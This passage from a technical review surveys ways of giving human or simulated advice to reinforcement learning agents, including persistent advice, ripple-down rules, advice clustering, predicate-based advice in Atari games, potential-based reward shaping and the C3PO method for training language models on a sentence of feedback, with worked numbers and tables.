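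With a long duration, an agent can also follow an instruction into squares where it is wrong. In another test, the simulated adviser had an instruction for every square and gave one on 20% of steps. Agents with S = 5 did better at first than agents with S = 1, but ended up with a worse policy because they kept walking into walls. An agent told to go right would reach a square beside a wall with the instruction still in force, and store the instruction for that square. It would then walk into the wall, stay in the same square and follow the stored instruction again, so only a new instruction could free it.

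Krening and Feigh attributed the problem to the simulated adviser, arguing that a person would notice it and correct it quickly. That seems likely, but they did not report testing different durations with human teachers.

Some instructions make sense for only one step. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*, Frazier and Riedl (2019) adapted the method to an agent that sees the game through its character's eyes and moves by turning and walking forward. If this agent kept following "turn left", it would spin on the spot. Their simulated adviser therefore gave compass directions, and the agent turned to face the given direction and then walked for two steps.

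An agent that followed each piece of advice for two steps learned faster than one that used it only once, although the adviser spoke equally often to both. It also spent less time along the walls of a hedge corridor where many places look alike. Continuing to follow an instruction is useful there because the agent can do so without recognising where it is.

Even when half of the instructions were random, the advised agents did better than an agent with no advice. If the random instructions were spread evenly over the four directions, about 62% of all instructions were still right.

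### What human teachers thought

Krening and Feigh then asked 24 people to each train the Newtonian agent and an agent that used Policy Shaping, which learns from critique such as "good job" or "that is a bad idea". According to Krening's 2018 preprint of *Newtonian Action Advice*, none of the participants was an expert in machine learning, and they included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. They could stop training whenever they were satisfied or had had enough, and then rated the agent on scales from 0 to 10.

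Participants found the Newtonian agent less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent, quicker to respond and clearer in how it used their input. They also rated its performance higher, but this difference was weaker (p = 0.035) and could be due to chance, because the researchers tested five ratings. The Newtonian agent earned more reward after less training time. The number of remarks people made did not differ significantly.

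The study doesn't show how much of this came from keeping the advice. The Newtonian agent's teachers used four words, each naming an action. The other agent's teachers could say what they liked, and software had to classify each remark as positive or negative. Similar software had often misread advice about Mario, and such mistakes would make any agent seem unresponsive.

Participants attributed their frustration to feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, complicated instructions and slow reactions. None of them mentioned training time or reward, which researchers usually measure. Krening and Feigh had also found that people become more frustrated when an agent follows advice only some of the time, because it seems to be ignoring them. This is a problem for the most common protection against wrong advice, which is to follow advice less and less often.

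### Storing advice for each state

Bignold and colleagues compared three ways of handling advice: using it once and discarding it, storing it for the state in which the adviser gave it, and storing it as a rule. Their main test was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The agent loses a point at every step. The car's position and speed are each divided into 20 intervals, which gives 400 states.

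All the advisers were computer programs. The "realistic" adviser matched the averages from an earlier trial with people, so it gave advice on 47.3% of steps and was right 94.9% of the time. The "pessimistic" adviser had half that frequency and half that accuracy, and the "optimistic" adviser gave correct advice on every step. The table shows the average number of times each adviser gave advice during an experiment.

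| Adviser | Advice discarded after use | Advice stored for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 54,083 | 253 |
| Realistic | 134,590 | 255 |
| Pessimistic | 193,170 | 63 |

With the realistic adviser, storing advice cut the number of interactions by a factor of more than 500, and the agent learned to solve the problem almost immediately. The agent that discarded the same kind of advice learned more slowly, though still faster than one with no advice.

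The experiment's design accounts for much of the reduction. The adviser never spoke about the same state twice to an agent that stored advice, so the number of interactions could not exceed 400. This rule also prevented the adviser from correcting a mistake, which a Newtonian agent's teacher can do.

### Following stored advice less and less often

Storing advice makes its errors more harmful. If the agent discards advice after using it, the adviser may be wrong about a state on one visit and right on the next, whereas a stored mistake affects every visit to that state. At the realistic adviser's accuracy, about 13 of 255 stored recommendations would be wrong.

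Bignold and colleagues showed that this is enough to ruin learning. An agent that always followed its stored advice did well for the first few episodes, then got worse as it collected more wrong recommendations. Eventually the car could no longer gain enough speed to leave the valley.

Bignold and colleagues' remedy was probabilistic policy reuse, in which the agent follows stored advice with a probability that falls over time, and otherwise follows its own policy. The idea comes from Fernández and Veloso's *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, in which an agent reused policies it had learned on earlier, similar tasks. At each step, that agent could follow an old policy, follow its current one or try a random action. Bignold and colleagues replaced the old policy with stored advice.

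Their agent always takes the recommended action when it receives advice. When it returns to that state, it follows the advice with a probability that starts at 80%. The rest of the time, it uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1. That probability of following the advice falls by 5% each episode, which could mean five percentage points or 5% of the current value. The table shows how much the two readings differ.

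| Episodes completed | Falling by 5 percentage points | Falling by 5% of the current value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 55% | 62% |
| 10 | 30% | 48% |
| 16 | 0% | 35% |
| 50 | 0% | 6% |

On either reading, the agent eventually relies on its own Q-values, which show it where the advice was wrong. With the realistic adviser, this agent did better than both the agent that always followed stored advice and the one with no advice. But because the schedule depends only on the number of episodes, advice for a state the agent reaches late has little influence, as with the soccer players.

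Even with gradual fading, the agent with the pessimistic adviser did worse when it stored the advice than when it discarded it. This adviser was wrong 52.6% of the time. An agent that discards the advice receives it on 23.7% of steps, so it follows wrong advice on about 12% of all steps. An agent that stores the advice starts out following wrong advice on about 42% of its return visits to advised states (0.8 × 0.526). The pessimistic adviser interacted with the agent only 63 times, probably because the car was stuck in a small part of the valley and rarely reached a new state.

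Bignold and colleagues also tested stored critique, which the agent received as extra reward each time it repeated the action. Permanent bonuses can teach an agent to go round in circles collecting them, so the fading is also meant to prevent this. With a realistic critic, storing the critique reduced the number of interactions from 486,503 to 117. The agent also learned faster than one without help, even though the critic was right only 48.5% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how such unreliable critique helped.

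### Rules with exceptions

When an agent stores advice state by state, the adviser still has to give a separate recommendation for nearly every state the agent visits. A rule covers many states, but the adviser has to get its conditions right. Bignold and colleagues used ripple-down rules, in which the adviser starts with a simple rule and adds exceptions as mistakes come up. Compton and Jansen proposed this method in 1988 after maintaining an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists.

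In the driving task of Bignold and colleagues, an agent drives a simulated car using the car's speed and readings from eight sensors that detect obstacles around it. At first the agent has only a default rule, to follow its own policy. Suppose the car is travelling at 2 metres per second with an obstacle on its left, and the adviser says "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right." The program adds this rule and stores the current state with it as the rule's cornerstone case.

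Later the car enters a narrow corridor at 3 metres per second. The rule tells it to turn right, into the other wall, and the adviser objects. The program then shows the two situations side by side:

| | Cornerstone case | Present case |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the left | yes | yes |
| Obstacle on the right | no | yes |
| Speed | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |

The adviser has to name a difference that justifies another action. The obstacle on the left won't do on its own, because it is present in both cases. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* gives the same requirement in its worked example. The adviser picks the obstacle on the right and recommends slowing down. There are now three nodes in the tree:

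| Node | Condition | Action | When the program checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | always true | follow own policy | always |
| Rule | obstacle on the left | turn right | always |
| Exception | obstacle on the right | slow down | only if there is an obstacle on the left |

The program uses the action from the last node whose condition is true. With an obstacle only on the left, the car turns right. In the corridor, it slows down. With an obstacle only on the right, the agent follows its own policy, because the program never reaches the exception.

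An exception can therefore change the advice only where the rule above it applies, and never for that rule's cornerstone case. The adviser doesn't need to know the rest of the tree. Exceptions can have their own exceptions, and one tree in *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) has five layers of them.

Comparing cases is much easier for an adviser than writing every condition in advance, as the soccer players' advisers had to do, but it doesn't settle the exact scope. The adviser in the corridor could have blamed the speed, which would give an exception for driving fast past any obstacle on the left. They would then have to choose a limit between 2 and 3 metres per second, and two examples don't show where it belongs.

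The exceptions are evidence of where the person meant the advice to apply. But Bignold and colleagues' agent follows the whole tree, including the exceptions, less and less often. If driving fast through a corridor earned more reward than slowing down, the agent would eventually drive fast.

### How much effort the rules save

Bignold and colleagues compared rules with advice stored for each state, using simulated advisers that knew about different parts of the problem. In the mountain car task, the best advice is to push in the direction the car is already moving, which takes two rules to express.

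| What the adviser knew about | Recommendations for single states | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, whole valley | 254 | 2 |
| Mountain car, left slope | 227 | 3 |
| Mountain car, lower half of left slope | 139 | 3 |
| Mountain car, bottom of valley | 45 | 3 |
| Driving, avoiding obstacles | 232 | 2 |

In each pair, the two agents performed about equally well. The advisers with less knowledge needed an extra rule because they also had to state where their advice applied.

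The two driving rules were to turn left if there was an obstacle on the right or close to the front right, and otherwise to turn right if there was one on the left or close to the front left. These rules cover 2,160 of the car's 2,304 possible states. They were imperfect because they didn't account for speed, and the reward was the car's speed minus 100 points for each collision. Both advised agents still did better than the one without advice.

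The driving test included no exceptions. In a corridor with obstacles on both sides, the rule about the right side still makes the car turn left. An exception could fix this, but the simulated adviser didn't have one to give. The advisers in these experiments worked from finished sets of rules, so the results don't show whether people can pick out the difference that matters.

Counting interactions also leaves out how long each one takes. Bignold and colleagues acknowledged that a rule probably takes more time and thought than a single recommendation, but they didn't measure either. In the driving task, rules save time only if writing one takes less than 116 times as long as naming an action. That seems easy for "turn left if there is an obstacle on the right", but less easy for a rule that needs exact positions and speeds.

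### When correct advice covers too little

Agents whose advisers knew only about the bottom of the valley unexpectedly ended up with worse policies than an agent with no advice, whether they stored the advice for each state or as rules. Bignold and colleagues suggested that the probability of following the advice fell too slowly, so the agents had not yet learned to ignore it.

This can't be the whole explanation. The advice was to push in the direction the car was moving, and it worked very well when it covered the whole valley, so an agent shouldn't have to ignore it at the bottom. Perhaps pushing that way at the bottom helps only if the agent also acts well on the slopes, where it had no advice. If so, where advice is useful depends partly on what the agent does elsewhere, and advice that is right in every state it covers can still fail to help on its own.

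### Extending advice to similar states automatically

Rules need an adviser who can state the conditions under which they apply. *Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2023) describes a method, called broad-persistent advising, in which a program groups similar states instead. When the adviser recommends an action for the present state, the agent stores it for the whole group. The program's grouping therefore determines where the advice applies, rather than the adviser or the rewards.

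The program forms the groups with k-means clustering. It places a chosen number of centres among the states, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps. Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking for the point where adding another no longer made the states in each group much more alike. They settled on three groups for an agent balancing a pole on a cart, and four for a simulated household robot whose state was a 64-by-64-pixel image.

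These groups are very coarse. A pole leaning slightly left and one leaning slightly right are nearly the same state by distance, but they need pushes in opposite directions. If both are in one group, advice for one is wrong for the other.

The method still helped somewhat. With the realistic adviser, the pole-balancing agent averaged a reward of 183.7 when it stored advice for groups and 178.9 when it discarded the advice. For the household robot, the averages were 616 and 451. The adviser spoke on about 47% of steps in every case, so the agents gained by using the same amount of advice better, and the adviser saved no effort. With the pessimistic adviser, the pole-balancing agents did worse than an agent without advice, whether or not they stored the advice.

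Coarse groups may have done little harm because the agents soon stopped using the stored advice. Nguyen and colleagues lowered the 80% probability of reusing it by 5% at every step rather than every episode. If this means 5% of the current value, the probability falls below 1% after 86 steps. In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, they warned that keeping advice for longer with so few groups could produce many wrong suggestions and prevent the agent from settling on a good policy.

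*Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Bignold and colleagues, 2022) presents the rules and the groups as two forms of the same approach. Its figure of 2 interactions instead of 232 comes from the driving agent that used rules, so it doesn't show that automatic grouping saves the adviser any work.

Liang and Cruz replaced the groups with a better measure of similarity. They trained a neural network to predict a teacher's action from recent states, then used its internal descriptions of those states to compare situations. In their tests, the more similar two descriptions were, the more similar the teacher's actions tended to be. This is close to what reusing advice requires, because advice for one state should carry over to another if the adviser would recommend the same action in both. However, the network learns from a teacher that can already perform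 the task, and a person who gives occasional advice supplies much less data.

When the agent has no fresh advice, it finds the five most similar stored situations that pass a threshold. If their recommendations agree closely enough, it takes a vote, or an average if the actions are numbers. With the four-legged robot, the agent reused advice 10% to 16% fewer times than it did using k-means with two groups, depending on the type of network, but it learned faster early on. So how well the advice fits the new state seems to matter more than how often the agent reuses it.

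Averaging can create bad advice. If some stored situations call for a push left and others a push right, the average may be hardly any push. The check for agreement is meant to prevent this, but in a pole-balancing task where the agent chose how hard to push, its reward fell later in training. Liang and Cruz thought unsuitable averaged advice might be the cause. Their method also doesn't check whether the original advice was right. When they lowered the adviser's accuracy to 90%, the method was about as sensitive to the errors as the others.

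## Atari agents told which features of a situation matter

Liang and Cruz's network learned from a teacher's actions which situations called for the same advice. An adviser can also give some of this information directly, by naming the features that led them to recommend an action. Golivand and colleagues built an agent that asks for these features, and called their method Relational Active Advice Elicitation (RAEL). They tested it on a block-stacking puzzle and on simplified versions of two Atari games. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby on the top floor.

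### Turning the screen into predicates

A program first finds the objects on the screen and lists the predicates that hold, such as "the player is on a ladder" or "the submarine is deeper than this diver". The agent uses this list as its state and estimates Q-values with a series of decision trees. Each tree tests predicates and corrects errors left by the earlier trees. A tree can test for "a diver" without specifying which one, so what the agent learns about two divers can apply to five.

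The list leaves a lot out. A very simple description of Kangaroo might use only three predicates: on a ladder, left of a ladder and right of a ladder. The state is then the same whether the ladder is one step away or ten. Like the Mario agent that wasn't given its own speed, this agent can't learn to treat the two situations differently.

### Asking where the policy is least certain

After each round of training, the agent plays some evaluation games and looks for the state in which it was least certain what to do. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of its policy:

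H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, and the sum runs over all actions. With four equally likely actions, the entropy is 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one action has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. The agent shows the person the state with the highest entropy, and the person names one or more preferred actions. This repeats until the agent reaches its limit on questions, which was 3 in Kangaroo and 5 in each of the other two tasks.

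Because the agent asks only a few questions, the person doesn't have to watch all of training, as Krening and Feigh's participants did. But entropy is an imperfect guide to where advice is needed. If two divers are equally far away on opposite sides, going left and going right may be equally good, and the agent could ask about a choice that doesn't matter. An agent that is confident but wrong has low entropy, so it won't ask. The agent also can't ask about parts of the game it never reached in its evaluation games.

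### One predicate out of eight

In an example from Golivand and colleagues, the Seaquest agent asks about a state described by eight predicates: two divers are visible (two predicates), the submarine is deeper than and to the right of each diver (four), the submarine faces left, and oxygen is low. The person recommends moving up and keeps only "oxygen is low" as the reason.

The agent stores the action with this condition, so the advice applies to every state in which oxygen is low. If the person gives no reason, the agent keeps all eight predicates as the condition. The table shows how much this difference matters when the situation changes slightly.

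| Change to the original situation | Only "oxygen is low" kept | All eight kept |
|---|---|---|
| The submarine turns to face right | advice applies | advice doesn't apply |
| One of the divers leaves the screen | advice applies | advice doesn't apply |
| A third diver appears | advice applies | advice applies |
| The submarine refills its oxygen | advice doesn't apply | advice doesn't apply |

Suppose there are at most two divers. Each can be off the screen or in one of four positions relative to the submarine, and the submarine can face either way, so there are 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 possible situations with low oxygen. One question with the short condition covers all 50, while one question with the long condition covers one. With the long condition, an agent that used all five questions on low oxygen would have advice for only a tenth of these situations.

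Naming a predicate is easier than writing a soccer rule, because the person picks from a list and gives no numbers. The designer decides once, for all advice, when oxygen counts as low. But the person can't name a condition that isn't on the list. In the standard version of Seaquest, the player loses a life by surfacing without a rescued diver, yet none of the eight predicates indicates whether a diver is on board. An adviser who knew the rule could say only "oxygen is low", which is also true when the submarine is empty and still has time to pick up a diver.

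### What the agent does with the advice

The agent follows stored advice through probabilistic policy reuse, so its chance of doing so can fall over time. It also changes its Q-values. When it takes the advised action *a* in a state *z* that meets the condition, it makes the ordinary Q-learning update and then stores

max( Q(z, a), highest Q-value of any other action in z + δ )

where δ is a small positive margin. The decision trees then learn from the stored value.

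Golivand and colleagues described the advice as a soft constraint, meaning that the agent can adapt if the advice is poor. Following the advice only with some probability leaves room to adapt, but the change to the Q-values makes adapting much harder. If the advised action is really worth 2, another action is worth 8 and δ is 0.1, the agent stores 8.1 for the advised action. It then tends to choose that action even after it has stopped consulting the advice, and each time it stores an inflated value again. The Mario agent avoided this by keeping its placeholder out of every update.

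### Results in the simplified games

Golivand and colleagues removed the thrown coconuts from Kangaroo and the missiles from Seaquest to make the results easier to interpret. They measured the average return (total reward per game) after 300,000 training steps. They also measured policy fidelity, the share of rules for good play that the agent's policy satisfied. The fidelity results for Kangaroo come from a version with a monkey that can punch the player.

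| Advice | Return, Kangaroo | Return, Seaquest | Fidelity, Kangaroo | Fidelity, Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not listed | not listed | 25% | 21% |
| Actions only | 51 | 40 | 75% | 44% |
| Actions and predicates | 55 | 110 | 100% | 75% |

Naming predicates made the biggest difference in Seaquest, where the return almost tripled. In Kangaroo, the return hardly changed. The fidelity figures there look more impressive than they are, because with only four rules, the difference between 75% and 100% is one rule.

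Neither return comes with error bars. The gap of 4 points in Kangaroo could easily be chance, and even the gap of 70 in Seaquest is hard to judge without knowing how much the runs varied. Scores for NUDGE, an earlier method that learns logical rules, varied widely in Seaquest, with a return of 20.2 and a spread of 18.55.

NUDGE scored 0 in Kangaroo, and two methods that rely on neural networks scored 0 in both games. Such networks often need millions of steps, so the comparison covers only early learning. None of the other methods received advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the advice and how much from the decision trees.

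OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the rules for measuring fidelity, based on what it predicted would earn a high reward. A high score therefore means the agent played as GPT-5 recommended, which may differ from what the adviser meant. The measure also favours agents that received advice in the form of rules, if the adviser and GPT-5 had similar ideas about the game. An agent that found a better strategy on its own could score badly.

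In the block-stacking puzzle, the agent that asked questions earned more reward and learned more steadily than an agent without advice. None of these tests compared questions about uncertain states with the same number of questions about randomly chosen ones, so they don't show how much the entropy measure contributed. The paper also reports no user study, so it is unclear how reliably people would pick the right predicates.

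### The kangaroo that climbed down to climb up

Golivand and colleagues also tried giving advice before training, in a version of Kangaroo without threats. The advice was "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", which they implemented by raising the Q-value of going up on ladders. The agent got stuck climbing down ladders so that it could climb them again. Without the advice, it had learned to play almost perfectly.

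The advice to go up was sensible on every rung, since the baby is at the top. The problem arose because raising the value of going up also raised the value of being on a ladder. The paper does not give the size of the increase, but the margin δ from the later method shows how such a loop can arise.

Suppose δ = 1, γ = 0.95, and the agent's description doesn't distinguish one rung from another. If being on a ladder has value V, staying there for another step is worth 0.95V, so the agent sets the value of going up to at least 0.95V + 1. Starting from 0, V rises to 1, then 1.95, then 2.85, and approaches 20. When the agent reaches the top, it estimates that stepping back onto the ladder is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19. It will turn back unless it expects more than 19 from going on, even though the game gave it no reward for climbing.

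The fidelity scores don't fully match this account. The agent given only the advice and the agent given no advice both satisfied all three rules for this version. Fidelity fell to two out of three only when the researchers combined the advice with extra rewards. Perhaps the rules didn't detect the loop, since an agent that keeps going back to a ladder could still satisfy a rule about going up. With the monkey present, fidelity was 25% both with advice before training and with no advice.

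### Why a one-sided bonus pays for loops

Extra rewards can cause the same behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a row of positions leading to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and any other move loses 1 point. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. The table applies these numbers to a ladder. The last column shows a version in which the agent also loses 3 points for each move down.

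| Move | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for going up | Gain of 3 going up, loss of 3 going down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up one rung | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Down one rung | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Up and back down | −2 | 1 | −2 |

With the one-sided bonus, each trip up and down earns 1 point. If future rewards count in full and the game has no time limit, an agent can earn more by repeating this forever than by collecting the 100 points at the goal. With γ = 0.95, the endless loop is worth only about 10.8, so an agent that has learned the value of a nearby goal will prefer the goal. Until it first reaches the goal, though, the loop is the best option it has found.

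Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### How potentials cancel the gain

The last column of the table is an example of potential-based shaping, a method introduced by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be the height of the rung. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

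F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Going up earns a reward because the potential rises, and coming down costs one because it falls. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, its extra rewards, discounted to the start, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the game goes on indefinitely and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent takes. For the optimal policy, the new Q-values are

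Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

Individual moves in a loop can still earn extra reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that only the total extra reward over the whole game has to be the same for every policy. In games that end, the designer should also set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise the agent might choose between two endings by their potentials instead of by the game's rewards.

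Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward, except a rescaling of the original reward, is safe in every task. Some other bonuses are harmless in particular games, but the designer has to know enough about the game to be sure.

### Fitting advice into a potential

The guarantee covers only the final policy. Faster learning depends on choosing good potentials, and the ideal potential for a state is the total reward that the best policy would earn from there. If the designer knew this, the agent would have little left to learn. One experiment in Klassen's slides used a rough estimate based on distance. The agent had to cross a grid in which each attempted move worked 80% of the time, so the estimated number of steps was the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential was minus that number.

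Height would be a natural potential for Kangaroo. But if the state includes only that the agent is on a ladder, and not how high it is, every rung has the same potential and climbing earns no bonus. The designer would have to add height to the state, since the adviser's sentence doesn't provide it.

Setting the starting Q-values can have the same effect as adding these rewards. As Bahrpeyma explains, Wiewiora proved this in 2003 for table-based Q-learners that use epsilon-greedy exploration. Such a learner with potential-based rewards behaves exactly like one without them whose Q-values in each state *s* start higher by Φ(s). Kadkol and Wong's more successful starting values had this form because they were the same for every action in a state.

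But "go up" is advice about an action, and a potential that depends only on the state can't favour one action directly. Wiewiora and colleagues extended the method to potentials Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions. The extended method subtracts Φ(s, a) from each action's value, so the agent has to add it back before comparing actions.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error of this kind in a published method that learns potentials from advice while the agent trains. The method corrected for the potentials' starting values instead of their current ones. On a two-by-two grid, with advice to move away from the goal, the agent never settled on the best route. With the right correction, the agent did settle on the best route, but it learned more slowly with good advice than with no advice.

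Their alternative keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns its ordinary Q-values from the game and a separate set of values from the advice. It adds the two when choosing an action, with a weight on the advice that falls to zero over a fixed number of episodes. In their tests, the agent learned faster with good advice and still found the best policy after bad advice. But Behboudian and colleagues chose the fading period according to the quality of the advice, which someone who doesn't know that quality can't do. On the small grid, they used 50 episodes for good advice and 5 for bad.

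Potential-based shaping and fading advice are both ways to make sure the agent ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, so neither would protect the varnish on the oak table.

### Explanations from a teacher's decision tree

The adviser can also be another program that has already learned the task. Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method in which such a teacher explains each action it recommends. The teacher is a neural network, which doesn't produce explanations by itself, so the method first trains a decision tree to imitate it. Each branching point in the tree tests a feature of the state, and each endpoint names an action. The explanation for an action is the series of tests that leads to it.

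A Seaquest tree might first test whether oxygen is low, then whether a diver is on board, and recommend moving up if both are true. The student stores this path and adds more as it receives advice, gradually rebuilding the parts of the teacher's tree that it needs. Stored advice applies to any state that passes the same tests, even if the rest of the state is very different. Over time, the student uses stored advice less and follows its own policy more. If no stored path covers the current state, the teacher can give new advice until its budget runs out.

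Guo and colleagues tested the method on Pacman, a soccer game and a simulated search-and-rescue task in which an engineer clears rubble so that a medic can reach the victims. Students that received explanations generally learned faster than those that received only actions, although the gain in soccer was slight. In the harder rescue task, with 14 rooms, students with explanations needed about 6,000 episodes to match the teacher. A method in which the teacher learned when to give advice took nearly 12,000, but the researchers ran it only once because it was so slow. In most tests, students lost a lot of reward when the advice budget ran out, though those with explanations tended to recover sooner.

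The explanations also help a student reject advice. In another test, the teacher had trained in a building without rubble, so its tree did not include rubble. In a room with rubble, the student ignored any advice whose explanation left rubble out and followed its own policy. These students reached the best possible reward within 10,000 episodes under each of four advice schedules. Students that started from scratch, or from a copy of a network trained without rubble, did not do so consistently.

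Unlike the Mario agent, this student can reject advice without trying it, because it can identify which features the teacher never encountered. But the test is crude, because the student would reject good advice if the new building differed only in the colour of its walls and colour were one of the student's features.

A path through the tree also differs from a predicate named by a person because it shows which tests the tree used to imitate the teacher, and these may include features that a person would consider irrelevant. The path can also omit a condition that always held during the teacher's training, such as the absence of rubble. A person may know about such a condition and can name it if it is on the list. Guo and colleagues designed their explanations with human students in mind but did not test whether people could understand them.

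A decision tree does have one practical advantage. Every state leads to exactly one endpoint, so the teacher's advice can't contradict itself. The conditions a person names, however, can overlap. Someone might tell the Seaquest agent to go up when oxygen is low and, in answer to a later question, to go down when a diver is below. If both conditions hold, Golivand and colleagues' published algorithm doesn't specify which advice to follow. With Bignold and colleagues' ripple-down rules, the adviser could make low oxygen an exception to the rule about divers.

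## Language models given one sentence of feedback

The Seaquest adviser picked conditions from a fixed list, so a program could check whether each one held. People who give feedback to a chatbot write their own conditions in ordinary words. The main example in Stephan and colleagues' paper is "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". The state here is the prompt x, the text the user sends to the language model. The action is the whole answer y, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer.

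This sentence specifies its scope more precisely than "Mario should jump on enemies", but it is still unclear, for example, whether it applies to a text message to the boss or an email to a colleague with the boss copied in. The model also has no game score to reveal its mistakes, so if it drops the emojis from a birthday message, it will not learn that this was wrong unless the user complains.

The simplest way to use a sentence of feedback is to add it to every prompt. Stephan and colleagues found that this changes many answers that should have stayed the same, even when the prompt tells the model to apply the feedback only where it is relevant.

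### Turning the sentence into examples

C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization) turns the sentence of feedback into training data. OpenAI's GPT-4 first lists categories of requests. It is instructed to make them only slightly broader than the topic of the feedback, so that each category includes some requests the feedback covers and some it doesn't. For each category, GPT-4 then writes in-scope prompts, where the feedback applies, and near-scope prompts, which look similar but whose answers shouldn't change. Out-of-scope prompts, which are unrelated to the feedback, come from an existing collection.

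The model to be trained first answers all these prompts without the feedback. It is then given the feedback and revises its answers to the in-scope prompts. Each in-scope prompt then has an original answer and a better one, while the other prompts have only the original. The user writes only the initial sentence of feedback.

One piece of feedback in the paper asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation. These are some of the prompts that go with it:

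| Prompt | Group | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | in-scope | code only |
| "How can I implement backprop in Python?" | in-scope | code only |
| "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" | near-scope | original answer |
| "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | near-scope | original answer |
| "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | out-of-scope | original answer |

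Without the near-scope prompts, a model could fit the examples with a crude rule such as "give only code whenever the prompt is about programming". The question about C++ libraries contradicts that rule. The question about Julia, another programming language, also contradicts "give only code whenever the prompt mentions Python". The question about Haiti contradicts neither rule. Near-scope prompts therefore provide most of the information about where the feedback applies, but the two in the table are still consistent with the rule "give only code whenever someone asks for code". GPT-4 would have to include a prompt like "Write a queue class in C++" to rule that out.

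### The three parts of the loss

Training adjusts the model to reduce a single number, the loss:

L = L_pref(in-scope) + λ₁ L_copy(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_copy(near-scope)

The first term teaches the feedback. It uses direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. For a prompt x with revised answer y⁺ and original answer y⁻, it is

L_pref = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

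Here π₀ is the model before training, π is the model during training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Stephan and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start, π and π₀ are the same, so the bracket is 0 and the term is 0.69. If training makes the revised answer ten times as likely and the original answer a tenth as likely, the bracket rises to 4.6 and the term falls to 0.49.

They also worked out where this term leads in theory. The ideal policy for an in-scope prompt is proportional to

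π₀(y|x) × ( π⁺(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )^(1/β)

where π⁺ is the model's policy when it revises an answer with the feedback in view. With β = 0.1, an answer that is twice as likely after revision gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times its original weight. The training therefore exaggerates the difference between original and revised answers, and this term does nothing to keep the change within scope.

The other two terms discourage the model from changing its answers to out-of-scope and near-scope prompts. For each such prompt, L_copy is −log π(y|x), where y is the model's original answer, so the loss rises if that answer becomes less likely. The term for out-of-scope prompts is weighted by λ₁ and the term for near-scope prompts by λ₂. Stephan and colleagues chose 0.2 for λ₁ and found that the exact value made little difference as long as it wasn't zero. Raising λ₂ above 0.1 made the model follow the feedback much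 less often where it applied, and hardly reduced overgeneralisation any further. Near-scope prompts resemble in-scope ones, so strong pressure to keep the old answers to near-scope prompts probably also makes the model keep its old answers to in-scope ones.

When the researchers made the model match all of its original next-word probabilities outside the feedback's scope, rather than just its original answers, it followed the feedback less well inside the scope.

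### What the method achieved

The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model, and 100 pieces of feedback, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4. For most of the feedback, GPT-4 compared each new answer with the original on a scale from −1 to 1, according to which followed the feedback better. For 14 pieces, such as those about the length of answers, simple rules replaced GPT-4. The in-scope score is the average of these comparisons. The out-of-scope score, which also covers near-scope prompts, is the average size of the change in either direction.

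| Method | In-scope score (higher is better) | Out-of-scope change (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, reasoning first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Training on revised answers, plus original answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
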